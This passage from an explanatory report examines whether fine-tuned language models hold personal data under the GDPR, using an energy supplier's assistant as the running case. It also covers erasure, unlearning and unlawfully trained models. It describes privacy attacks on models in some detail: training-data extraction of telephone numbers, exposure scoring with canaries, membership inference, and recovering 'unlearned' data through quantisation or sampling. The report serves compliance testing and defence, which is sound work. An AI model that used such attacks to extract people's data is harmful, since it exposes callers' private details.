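The argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because the file stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and no single number relates to her. The relevant question is whether someone can recover the information from all the numbers together, and the EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. HmbBfDI replies to a similar comparison with encryption that no key can restore a model's complete training data. That is true, but the EDPB's test for anonymity concerns each individual person. A model fails it if it can still reproduce one caller's telephone number, even if it has lost all trace of the other 5,999 callers.

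In its other argument, HmbBfDI accepts that people have got fine-tuned models to reproduce training data, but doubts that this matters legally. It argues that matching text may be a coincidence, that attacks take expertise and money, that an attacker needs the training data to check the result, and that the attack may be a crime. Experiments can test most of these points.

### Recovering telephone numbers from a fine-tuned model

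A model has memorised something when it retains information from a particular training example rather than a general pattern. Extraction means getting that information out of the model. By 2021, researchers had recovered names and addresses from GPT-2, an early language model. Later work found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in training and the length of the prompt.

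Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, in conditions fairly close to those of a company with its own archive. They fine-tuned both on 14,500 ordinary emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, plus 2,000 emails containing a telephone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training set, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text that came before a number, let it continue with the most likely tokens, and counted only exact matches.

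| Appearances in the training set | Numbers recovered from Qwen | Numbers recovered from Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 448 of 1,000 (45%) | 335 of 1,000 (34%) |
| Twice | 152 of 250 (61%) | 94 of 250 (38%) |
| Three times | 219 of 250 (88%) | 170 of 250 (68%) |
| Four times | 225 of 250 (90%) | 163 of 250 (65%) |
| Five times | 236 of 250 (94%) | 184 of 250 (74%) |

Coincidence cannot explain this many exact matches, even for numbers that appeared only once. The method needed only one prompt per number and no rare expertise.

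The experiment also suggests that an attacker can often tell which answers are correct without having the training data. Al Sahili and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to correct numbers with those it assigned to invented ones. When they picked one of each at random, the correct number had the higher probability about 91% of the time. The attacker would need to see these probabilities, which a customer chat window does not normally display.

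The figures do not directly measure the risk to the energy supplier's callers. The attacker had the exact words before each number, which few outsiders would have for a telephone call. A dismissed employee with old transcripts would have them, and a former husband who sat next to the customer during the call might remember some of them. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so some of these numbers may already have been in the models' pre-training data. But even a much lower rate would be hard to call insignificant, and a model can output someone's number by accident, without an attack or a crime.

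### Measuring exposure

Counting exact matches misses weaker traces. A model may rank a customer's real number among the ten likeliest without ever printing it. Researchers therefore measure a secret's exposure, which compares its rank with the number of possible secrets:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

A six-digit customer number, for example, has 1,000,000 possible values. The tester gives the model the start of the customer's conversation, calculates the model's probability for each value as the continuation, and ranks the values from most to least likely.

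| Rank of the real number | Calculation | Exposure in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.93 − 0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.93 − 9.97 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 19.93 − 18.93 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 − 19.93 | 0 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses someone would need when working down the list. A low positive score is not evidence of memorisation by itself. If the model has learned nothing about a number, the number's rank is random and the average exposure is about 1.44 bits, according to *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026). About one unmemorised number in 1,024 will also score 10 bits or more by chance, so the supplier should expect about six among 6,000 callers. The supplier needs a comparison group of numbers that were never in the training set to interpret the result.

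Exposure doesn't measure how likely a leak is, because a model can rank the right number first and still answer with something else. Testers therefore have to count exact matches as well.

### Bank customers with invented reference codes

The most relevant use of this measure for customer service is in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, to recognise what each customer wanted. This raised its accuracy from 56% to more than 91%. Among the 10,003 training examples, they planted questions from 64 invented customers, each with a name and a four-digit reference code. Such planted secrets are called canaries. With 10,000 possible codes, exposure can be at most 13.29 bits.

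In every planted example, the answer the model had to learn contained the code. In one version the customer's question also contained the code, and in another the question had "[redacted]" in its place. The researchers later hid the code and tested whether the model could supply it.

When the question had contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, about the level expected by chance. The model had learned to copy a code from question to answer, and when given a different code, it copied that one every time. When the question had been redacted, the model could produce the right answer only by associating the code with the customer's name and the rest of the question, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

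Redacting only one side of a conversation can make memorisation worse. For example, the supplier's software might delete the account number when the customer says it but miss it when the agent reads it back. If the model is trained to produce the agent's words, it is then rewarded for memorising the number, because it can't copy it from the customer's line. The supplier should check the agents' lines at least as carefully as the customers'. Leaving the number in both places would not solve the problem, because the training set would then contain unnecessary personal data.

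The experiment gives some support to HmbBfDI's view that language models never store personal data, since a model can process a secret 64 times and retain no measurable trace of it. But whether a trace remains depends on how a company trains the model, which contradicts HmbBfDI's general claim and fits the EDPB's case-by-case test better.

The anonymity test is demanding because it has to be met for every data subject, while experiments usually report medians. If the median exposure of 6,000 callers is 1 bit, half have higher exposure, and a few may be fully exposed. A company that wants to call its model anonymous has to look at the worst cases.

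### Finding out who was in the training set

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. A typical method checks whether the model assigns the record a higher probability than similar text that was not in the training data. For the energy supplier's general sample, a successful attack would reveal only that someone had called. If the supplier had trained an assistant specifically on hardship calls, the attack would reveal that the person had trouble paying.

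The evidence on how well membership inference works is mixed. Al Sahili and colleagues summarise one benchmark in which existing methods did little better than guessing. Other benchmarks reported high success, but critics found that their training and comparison texts came from different periods, so a simple word count could separate them without using the model. A 2025 study of models with up to a billion parameters found that strong attacks can succeed but are of limited use when training goes through the data only once. It also found that the records most vulnerable to membership inference are not necessarily the easiest to extract, so a supplier that has tested for one risk still has to test for the other.

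### Repetition and small datasets

A model can train on the same call many times. If the supplier turns a call into eight question-and-answer pairs and trains on the dataset three times, the model trains on parts of that call 24 times. There is more repetition if the agent reads an account number back twice or if software generates variations of each pair. The supplier can limit this by removing duplicates, taking fewer pairs from each call and stopping after one pass if the assistant is good enough.

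Fine-tuning datasets are also small compared with the models. At 1,500 words per call, 6,000 calls contain 9 million words. A model with 20 billion parameters has more than 2,000 parameters for each word, which leaves ample room to retain individual details. The EDPB wants companies to document this ratio and analyse its effect. Training only a small set of additional weights, a common and cheaper form of fine-tuning, does not solve the problem, because the findings of Al Sahili and colleagues come from models trained this way.

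Adding more calls would give each one less influence on the result, but the supplier would still have to show that it needs them.

Memorisation also depends on when in training the model sees the data, but the effect follows no simple rule. In the Banking77 experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the model some codes eight times each, either early or late in training. When the size of the weight adjustments stayed constant, median exposure was 3.68 bits for early codes and 13.29 bits for late ones. When the adjustments shrank towards the end, as they do in many training runs, the order reversed, with 8.76 bits for early codes and 1.32 bits for late ones.

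Exposure also depended on the other planted codes. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when all the codes appeared equally often, but reached the maximum when the researchers included codes that appeared more often. A customer's risk may therefore depend partly on which other calls the supplier trains on.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The software caps the adjustment that each training example can cause and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee compares two training runs, one with the customer's data and one without. For every possible result:

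P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data) + δ

The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose a model trained without the customer's call would guess her six-digit number with a probability of one in a million. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits the probability after training on her call as follows:

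| ε | e^ε | Highest probability of guessing her number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | About 3 in a million |
| 3 | 20 | About 20 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 3,000 in a million, or 0.3% |

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation use nearly the same comparison. To decide whether a conclusion about someone comes from her data, the EDPB suggests removing her records and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, the supplier's assistant might generate the statement that callers who have lost their jobs often need payment plans. It would do so without this customer's call, so the statement is not information about her. But if the assistant can produce her account number only when her call was in the training set, the number came from her data.

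Differential privacy protects whatever unit the company chooses, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. If the supplier sets ε at 1 for each question-and-answer pair and a customer's call produced eight pairs, the guarantee for all her data is weaker, at ε = 8. A guarantee for each caller does little to protect the agent, who may speak in hundreds of the calls.

Noise also makes a model less accurate, particularly on rare subjects, because there are few examples to outweigh it. An assistant trained this way might answer questions about meter readings well but make mistakes about unusual faults. The EDPB's 2024 opinion describes privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy as crucial when regulators assess a model's training, but no single measure settles whether the model is anonymous. A supplier that writes "trained with differential privacy" in its file without stating ε,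 δ and the protected unit has given very little evidence of how well the training protects personal data.

### What to document before calling a model anonymous

The company has to prove that its model is anonymous. The EDPB says a regulator may find a breach of the accountability principle if it cannot confirm from the documentation that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model. The table adapts the list in the EDPB's opinion to the energy supplier's assistant.

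| Document | What it should contain |
| --- | --- |
| Impact assessment | The assessment, or the reasons for not carrying one out, and the data-protection officer's advice |
| Training data | How the supplier chose and redacted the calls, and how many errors remained in a checked sample |
| Training method | Size of the model and dataset, number of passes, removal of duplicates, and any differential privacy settings |
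| Possible attackers | What customers, relatives, agents, the vendor and a thief with the weights could each do |
| Tests | Who tested the model, when, by which methods and with what results |
| Information for users | The remaining risks, and the safeguards that anyone who deploys the model must keep in place |

The tests should cover at least extraction, membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. Passing them is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the supplier tried. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and varying when the planted examples appear and which other examples accompany them. Otherwise a company could, even unintentionally, choose the test conditions that make its model look safest.

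The supplier could invent 200 customers, plant 100 of them in the training set and keep the other 100 for comparison. Some of the planted customers would appear once and others eight times, with their numbers in the questions, the answers or both. After training, the testers would switch off the assistant's access to the customer database, so any number it produced must have come from the weights.

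Testers would also have to prompt the model with the openings of real calls, because invented customers may not resemble real ones, and ask it ordinary questions such as "Which customers have a dialysis machine at home?" *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that word-for-word memorisation does not reliably predict what such questions can reveal. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that exact matching overlooks imperfect copies and can create the illusion that a model has memorised nothing. For example, a search for only "the machine that Dad needs at night" would miss "her father's night-time machine".

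The supplier would have to repeat this work whenever it retrains the model, and review the result when researchers publish a better attack. If only the supplier's own agents use the assistant, it may be cheaper to assume that the model contains personal data, restrict access to the weights and apply the GDPR to it. A supplier that wants to give the model to other companies has more reason to try to prove that it is anonymous, but must also test it against many more potential attackers.

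## Can one customer's data be erased from a trained model?

A company can replace a trained model with a new one trained without a particular customer's call, but no known method reliably removes the call's influence from an existing large language model. Lawyers and regulators disagree on whether the GDPR requires a company to retrain the model.

After its customer withdrew her consent on 12 May, the energy supplier could delete the transcript of her call and the training entries made from it. But its agents still use the March model, which it fine-tuned on her call and 5,999 others. That model may be able to repeat what she said.

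### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles a person to erasure "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- the company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies;
- the person has successfully objected, or has objected to direct marketing;
- the company processed the data unlawfully;
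- EU or national law requires the company to erase them;
- an online service collected them from a child on the basis of consent.

The customer bases her erasure request on her withdrawal of consent. The supplier may refuse only to the extent that it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. None of these covers an assistant that drafts replies about tariffs. The exception for legal claims covers the passage in which she accepted her payment plan, but not a model trained on the rest of the call.

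### Does the right reach the weights?

The right to erasure in Article 17 covers personal data, so it applies to a model's weights only if they contain some. Hamburg's authority holds that language models store no personal data, so it would apply the right only to the training set. The French authority, CNIL, disagrees. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) says that people can exercise their rights over the training data and over any model that is not anonymous.

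Whether Article 17 covers trained models is still an open question, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), although researchers who work on erasure often assume that it does. The paper describes requiring the deletion of a whole model because one person asks as an extreme reading of the article, since the model also reflects the data of thousands of others.

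Computer scientists and lawyers also mean different things by erasure. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual technical definition, under which a method must produce the same range of possible models as training without the person's data. It must therefore remove every influence of her call, including whatever the model learned from it about wording a polite refusal. Article 17 does not clearly require that much, because a polite phrase is not information about her. If the supplier could permanently remove what the model learned about her job loss, her father's illness and her account number, it could reasonably argue that it had complied.

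The supplier first has to find out whether the model can produce any of the customer's data. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models set up a procedure for querying the model with selected prompts, using details the person supplies. The supplier should run this test before it deletes the customer's training entries, because the opening words of her call make the best prompts. If the test finds nothing but cannot rule out that the model has memorised something, CNIL advises telling her so.

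CNIL also accepts that a company may often be unable to identify a particular person within a model, in which case Article 11 of the GDPR may excuse it from acting. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, warn that reading this excuse broadly would create a dangerous loophole. But they acknowledge that attacking a model to find one person's data may expose other people's. The energy supplier could hardly use the excuse, because it numbered its calls and knows which entries came from the customer's calls.

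### Retraining without the call

The most dependable way to erase a customer's data is to delete the model, remove the customer's entries from the training set and train a new model. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, considers this an effective way to implement the right to erasure. It works well for small models but becomes very expensive for large ones, and the developer must still have the training data.

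The cost depends on how much of the model the company trained. A developer that trained a large model from scratch would have to repeat the entire process. The energy supplier only fine-tuned a model that someone else had built without the customer's call, so it can repeat the fine-tuning from that original model with the other 5,999 calls. If this costs €500 in computing and €1,500 in staff time for testing, one withdrawal costs €2,000, and retraining after each of 100 withdrawals costs €200,000.

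The supplier has to start from the original model. If its September training run started from the March weights, the new model would keep whatever the March model had learned from her call, even with her entries removed from the training set. A company that keeps updating one model has this problem with every version, because each builds on all the earlier ones.

The supplier can prove that it retrained properly with records of which calls went into the training run, which weights the run started from and when it took place. Comparing the two sets of weights cannot prove this, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Shrishak adds that two models can have similar weights even if their training data did not overlap.

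Retraining also removes only the data the supplier has found. If the customer's former husband mentioned her job loss when he called about the same account, that remark stays in the training set unless someone looks for it.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method that makes retraining cheaper by limiting how far each person's data can spread. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The energy supplier could use it as follows:

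1. It divides the 6,000 calls into 20 equal groups, or shards, of 300.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, without sharing any updates between them.
3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. When the assistant has to answer a question, software combines the predictions of all 20 models.

The customer's call has affected only one of the 20 models. When she withdraws consent, the supplier retrains that model on its remaining 299 calls, about 5% of the data. The slices save more time, because the supplier can restart from the last copy saved before her call was added. It then has to delete the later copies, which may also contain her data.

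The saving shrinks as withdrawals accumulate. If they fall on the shards at random, the average number of shards that *n* withdrawals leave untouched is:

untouched shards = 20 × (19/20)ⁿ

On average, ten withdrawals leave about 12 of the 20 shards untouched, 60 leave 0.9, and 100 leave 0.1. The total amount of retraining therefore depends on whether the supplier acts on each withdrawal separately or handles them in batches. The table gives this work in full training runs over all 6,000 calls, without accounting for slices.

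| How the supplier handles 100 withdrawals | Without shards | With 20 shards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 100 runs | 5 runs |
| Ten batches of 10 | 10 runs | 4 runs |
| One batch of 100 | 1 run | 0.99 runs |

Even with shards, retraining separately for every withdrawal adds up to the equivalent of five full training runs, so the supplier needs to batch requests. But a single large batch affects nearly every shard, and sharding then saves almost nothing over ordinary retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than three requests per shard. For the supplier, that limit is 60 withdrawals, or 1% of the callers in its training set.

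The measured gains were modest. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight erasure requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about two points.

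All these systems sorted inputs into fixed categories, so their component models could vote. Twenty language models would write 20 different replies, so the supplier would have to combine their probabilities for each successive word. That means running all 20 whenever a customer asks a question, and each would have learned from only 300 calls. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer cannot apply the method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that it is very expensive for large generative models.

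The supplier should put all eight question-and-answer pairs from a call in the same shard, because if they were scattered at random, one withdrawal would affect between six and seven shards on average. Grouping by call does not help with an agent who speaks in 300 of the calls, since her data would still be in practically every shard.

The supplier could also put data from the callers most likely to withdraw into the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that this reduces the expected work further, but the supplier would have to guess who will object. Shrishak warns that deletions can harm accuracy most for groups with few examples, which for the supplier might be callers with a particular regional accent.

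### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by changing the weights of the existing model. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to increase the model's error on the unwanted text. Lowering the probability of the customer's account number from 0.25 to 0.01, for example, raises the error from about 1.39 to 4.61. Developers usually train on other examples at the same time so that the model can still answer ordinary questions.

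Erasing one call this way might take minutes, but it requires the text being erased, so the supplier would have to keep the customer's eight entries until the process was finished.

Nobody can be sure the method has worked. Shrishak describes a common test that uses a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular data was used in training. If the attack is right only about half the time, the developer counts the deletion as a success. But a well-built model may resist this attack without any unlearning, so passing the test is weak evidence that the data was erased.

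Unlearning can also expose the data it was meant to remove. Someone with access to the model before and after the change can compare its answers, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Exact methods carry this risk too. Processing many withdrawals together should make it harder to attribute a difference to one person.

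### Forgotten text that comes back

Recent tests show that models often still contain information that unlearning seemed to remove. One way to bring it back is quantisation, which companies routinely use to save memory and money by storing each weight with fewer digits. Developers keep the weight changes small during unlearning so that the model stays useful, and rounding can undo them. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.405, both values become 0.4 when rounded to one decimal place.

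In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They took questions that a model could no longer answer after unlearning, quantised the model, and checked how many it then answered correctly. The table gives the results for direct questions.

| Method | What it does to the unwanted text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
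| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the model's error on it | 85.7% | 79.7% | 77.7% |
| Negative preference optimisation | Treats it as an answer to avoid | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.9% |
| Task vector | Subtracts the change that training on it causes | 39.0% | 66.4% | 56.8% |
| RMU | Disturbs the model's internal representation of it | 59.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| PALU | Makes the first words of the answer unpredictable | 4.0% | 51.2% | 0.0% |
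| Attention shifting | Draws attention away from its important words | 55.9% | 79.0% | 0.0% |

Attention shifting resisted quantisation completely on the largest model, but 90.8% of the forgotten answers returned when the researchers sampled varied replies instead of always taking the most likely one. A supplier that tests only one kind of recovery could easily choose a method that fails against another.

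Indirect questions can also recover information that was meant to be erased. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that can no longer state an actor's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. Similarly, the supplier's assistant might no longer mention the father's dialysis machine but still say that the household is protected from disconnection for medical reasons.

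None of the six methods combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and a useful model. On the Wikidata facts, PALU removed 93% of the Llama model's ability to answer the chosen questions and resisted most attempts at recovery, but the model's score on a general reasoning test fell by half. RMU preserved 99.2% of that score but removed much less of the model's ability to answer the chosen questions.

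These percentages do not transfer directly to customer calls, because Qian and colleagues studied factual knowledge and expressly excluded private details that a model has memorised. A customer's account number may appear in only one text, whereas a fact about a famous actor appears in thousands, so the account number could be easier to remove. The supplier would have to test its own model to find out.

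Newer methods do better in some respects. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests a method on MUSE, a benchmark that measures how much unwanted text and knowledge from news articles and books a model retains. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, the score for word-for-word recall of the news articles rose from 1.10 to 5.79, which is still low, and the score for knowledge of their content rose from 19.37 to 28.80. Neither score rose for the books. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also reports that models generally retain more at 4 bits than at 8.

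Further training can also bring back forgotten information, and the supplier plans to train the model again in September. The fairest test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, trains both models on the forgotten examples with the same schedule and compares how their scores change. If the unlearned model recovers the customer's details much faster than the other model learns them, it had probably kept a trace of them.

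Measures of unlearning can be unreliable. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies 20 of them to 150 unlearned models and checks whether the results hold up after the models are compressed by 4-bit quantisation and after one more pass of training. A supplier should therefore test the compressed version that customers will use, and repeat the tests after every update.

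### Removing data and suppressing answers

Developers can also leave the weights alone and block unwanted answers. A filter might replace any account number in a draft reply with asterisks before the agent sees it. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing outputs in this way has a different aim from removing what went into the model, although researchers now call both "unlearning".

They argue that neither filtering a model's output nor retraining it can replace the other. If the supplier filters out the customer's account number, the number may still be in the weights, and someone who copies the model can bypass the filter. If the supplier retrains the model without her call, the new model may still generate her number by chance because it has learned what account numbers look like. It may also infer something private about her from other people's data. For example, if an agent types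 in that a caller has lost her job and has a relative on home dialysis, the model might output that she is probably behind with her bills, even if it was never trained on her call.

The customer withdrew consent to the use of her call for training, so her complaint is about the training data. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be irrelevant in such a case, and that later inferences may not matter if they rest on data the company can lawfully use. By contrast, someone whose telephone number keeps appearing in a chat window would gain more from a filter that works today than from retraining in three months.

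Suppression has a precedent in search engines. Bogen and colleagues compare output filters with a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice required Google to remove links from its results for certain searches, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The comparison helps the energy supplier only a little, because Google was linking to pages that others had published, while the supplier itself collected the customer's call and used it to build the model.

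A filter that blocks named people needs a list of their names, so the supplier would have to keep some of the data the customer wanted deleted. CNIL warns that this list may also help attackers work out who objected. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data in any answer, but these would still miss indirect remarks about her father's illness.

### Waiting for the next training run

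Most companies will find it cheapest to delete the source data at once and train a new model without it at the next scheduled run. CNIL accepts periodic retraining that deals with several requests together, but the usual deadline for answering requests still applies.

The customer's withdrawal on 12 May therefore gives the supplier until 12 June, or until 12 August if it extends the deadline. Its next training run is on 7 September, almost four weeks after the extended deadline. CNIL would let it use filters until then, but bringing the run forward would be safer. If the supplier retrained every two months, no request would wait longer than two months.

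Even retraining within the three months may not satisfy Article 17, because the deadline for a reply and the duty to erase without undue delay are separate rules. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report on the authorities' coordinated review, describes a similar problem at companies that deleted data from backups in stages over long periods. One authority found it difficult to conclude that this was quick enough. The supplier has a better case if it can give a reason for its schedule, such as the time it needs to test each new model, than if it retrains when convenient.

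Shrishak suggests combining a schedule for retiring models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one call can affect the model. The company would delete source data immediately but replace the model only after enough requests had accumulated to matter. This is a compromise, because differential privacy never reduces a call's influence to zero. Shrishak does not say how many requests would be enough.

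After the new run produces a clean model, the supplier still has to delete the March model, including the copy on its vendor's servers and any copies saved for testing. Otherwise, nothing has been erased from the old model.

### What the authorities accept

Guidance by the French regulator CNIL and Shrishak's EDPB-commissioned report both say that retraining works best, but CNIL is more willing to accept substitutes. The table compares the two documents. Shrishak's report, finished in March 2024, is not an official EDPB position.

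| Method | CNIL | Shrishak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | The most effective method, but a company may refuse if the cost is disproportionate | Implements the right effectively, but costs a great deal for large models |
| Unlearning without full retraining | Promising research that companies must follow | Sharding is the best-known exact method; approximate methods lack strong guarantees |
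| Output filters | A fallback if the company shows that users cannot get round them | Many shortcomings, and easy to get round for users who have the weights |
| Scheduled retraining | Acceptable, with filters in the meantime if necessary | Possible in combination with differential privacy |

Both prefer companies to avoid the problem by anonymising data before training. CNIL's condition for filters is also hard to meet, since most filters can be circumvented.

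The coordinated review covered how 764 companies and public bodies handle erasure in general. More than a dozen authorities reported difficulties with the exceptions in Article 17. Some organisations applied an exception without examining the individual request, and some kept no record of their reasons. The EDPB recommends putting those reasons in writing and involving legal staff in refusals. A supplier that answers every request with "we cannot remove data from AI models" would also be making the mistake of refusing requests without examining them individually.

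The review also found companies that masked a few details in the data and treated it as anonymous instead of deleting it. Removing only the customer's name from the training set after her withdrawal would not anonymise her data either.

Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. If the supplier receives similarly few, it can afford to retrain the model for every request. But if a campaign group urged customers to withdraw, requests could rise within a week to more than the supplier can afford to handle this way.

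### Is disproportionate effort a defence?

Article 17 contains no exception for disproportionate effort. Article 14 has one for the duty to inform people whose data came from another source, and the EDPB discusses the phrase in that sense in its draft guidelines on web scraping. Article 19 has one for the duty to tell recipients about an erasure. Article 17(2) mentions cost and available technology, but only for the duty to inform other controllers when a company has made data public. The legislators evidently knew how to limit a duty by the effort or cost involved, but did not do so for erasure itself.

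Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars, Juliussen and co-authors, who argue that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method proven to guarantee erasure. By contrast, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the company's freedom to conduct a business, taking into account the expense and environmental impact of retraining. Under Recital 4 of the GDPR, which supports CNIL's approach, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights.

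In one of CNIL's two examples, a public figure asks for their data to be erased from a large language model trained on public sources. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the other, a claimant discovers that an insurer's model, trained on real claims, reveals how much he received. The insurer must in principle offer a solution, even though he had not objected to the training beforehand. The energy supplier's assistant is much closer to the insurer's model, because it was built from private dealings with customers and is comparatively cheap to retrain.

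CNIL's balancing also fits some grounds for erasure better than others. CNIL argues that the right to erasure essentially follows from the right to object, which a company can resist on compelling grounds. This is true when the supplier relies on legitimate interest, but not when a customer withdraws consent, because the GDPR then provides for no weighing of interests, or when the supplier processed the data unlawfully. In those cases, a supplier that refuses erasure because of the cost has to rely on general principles of proportionality, and a court might well reject that defence.

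CNIL goes further on consent, saying that a company need not keep identifying data just so that people can withdraw consent, provided it told them this and they agreed, for instance after learning that erasure from the model would be impossible. This is hard to reconcile with Article 7(3), which lets people withdraw consent at any time and does not provide for waiving that right. The energy supplier could not use the argument anyway, because its agent told the customer in January that she could withdraw whenever she liked.

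A company also weakens its case if it caused the difficulty itself. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into its systems from the start. If the supplier kept the original model and a list of training calls, retraining costs €2,000, and the company can hardly argue that this is disproportionate for a call about debt and a father's illness. If the supplier kept neither, it may have to rebuild the assistant from scratch, but a regulator would probably ask why the company had not planned for withdrawals of consent, which the GDPR expressly allows.

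CNIL warns that companies may later have to grant requests they can refuse now, as techniques for finding and removing data improve. A supplier that refuses a request because of the cost should therefore record when and why it refused, and reconsider the next time it trains the model.

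## What limits apply to derived models and to models trained unlawfully?

How far the GDPR restricts a model trained on customers' calls depends mainly on whether the model still contains personal data. This applies both when the company had no right to train the model and when it trained the model lawfully but now wants to use it for something else.

### Using a model after unlawful training

Suppose the energy supplier fine-tunes its assistant on 6,000 calls, relying on consent as its legal basis. The supplier then discovers in an audit that in 300 of them the agent clicked "customer agrees" without asking, so it had no legal basis for training on those calls. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB sets out three scenarios for a model trained without a legal basis.

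| Who uses the model | Does it still contain personal data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that trained it | Yes | The authority decides case by case whether the use is unlawful too |
| Another company | Yes | The authority examines both companies, and the new user must have checked the model's origin |
| Either company | No, because the developer made it anonymous first | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, only to new personal data that people enter |

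When the same company keeps using the model, the authority has to consider whether training and use serve separate purposes. The supplier trained the assistant only to run it, so it would struggle to argue that the purposes are separate. If it relies on legitimate interest to run the assistant, the earlier breach also counts against it in the balancing test. Callers who never agreed to the training are unlikely to expect the supplier to keep using the resulting model.

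The opinion addresses only the lack of a legal basis, so it does not cover what happens to a model if the supplier had valid consent but broke another rule, such as one on security.

### Orders to erase a dataset or a model

An authority that finds a breach can fine the company, order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or temporarily restrict the processing. If partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, where that is proportionate. The authority can order the erasure of personal data even if no caller has asked for it.

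Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the risks to people, how serious the breach is, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. The authority may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The energy supplier numbered its calls and kept the original model, so it can remove the 300 calls and repeat the fine-tuning for about €2,000. An authority would then have little reason to stop the whole project, although the supplier would still have to delete the first fine-tuned model. If none of the 6,000 callers had validly consented, the supplier would have no calls left to retrain on.

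Considering financial feasibility is awkward because the more a company has spent on unlawful training, the stronger its argument against deletion. But more expensive models usually use more data, which weighs in favour of deletion.

National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites Italy's data-protection code, which prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept limits on how it builds models in a US case over its voice assistant Alexa. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, Amazon deleted children's recordings when parents asked but kept the transcripts, which it could use to develop products. Amazon neither admitted nor denied this. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) prohibits Amazon from using deleted voice data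 to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. But it expressly allows Amazon to keep using models it built before the deletion.

The FTC demanded more in a parallel settlement with Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, which had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Neither settlement is a precedent under the GDPR. The Alexa terms may give people less than European law does, since Article 17 can also cover an existing model that contains their data.

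### Does anonymity reward unlawful training?

One objection to the EDPB's third scenario is that a supplier could gain from unlawful training. It could train on all 1.2 million calls without asking anyone, make sure that the model retained no personal details, and delete the recordings. It would then own an assistant that a law-abiding competitor could not have built. Keeping personal details out of the model would not restore the control over their data that callers lost during training.

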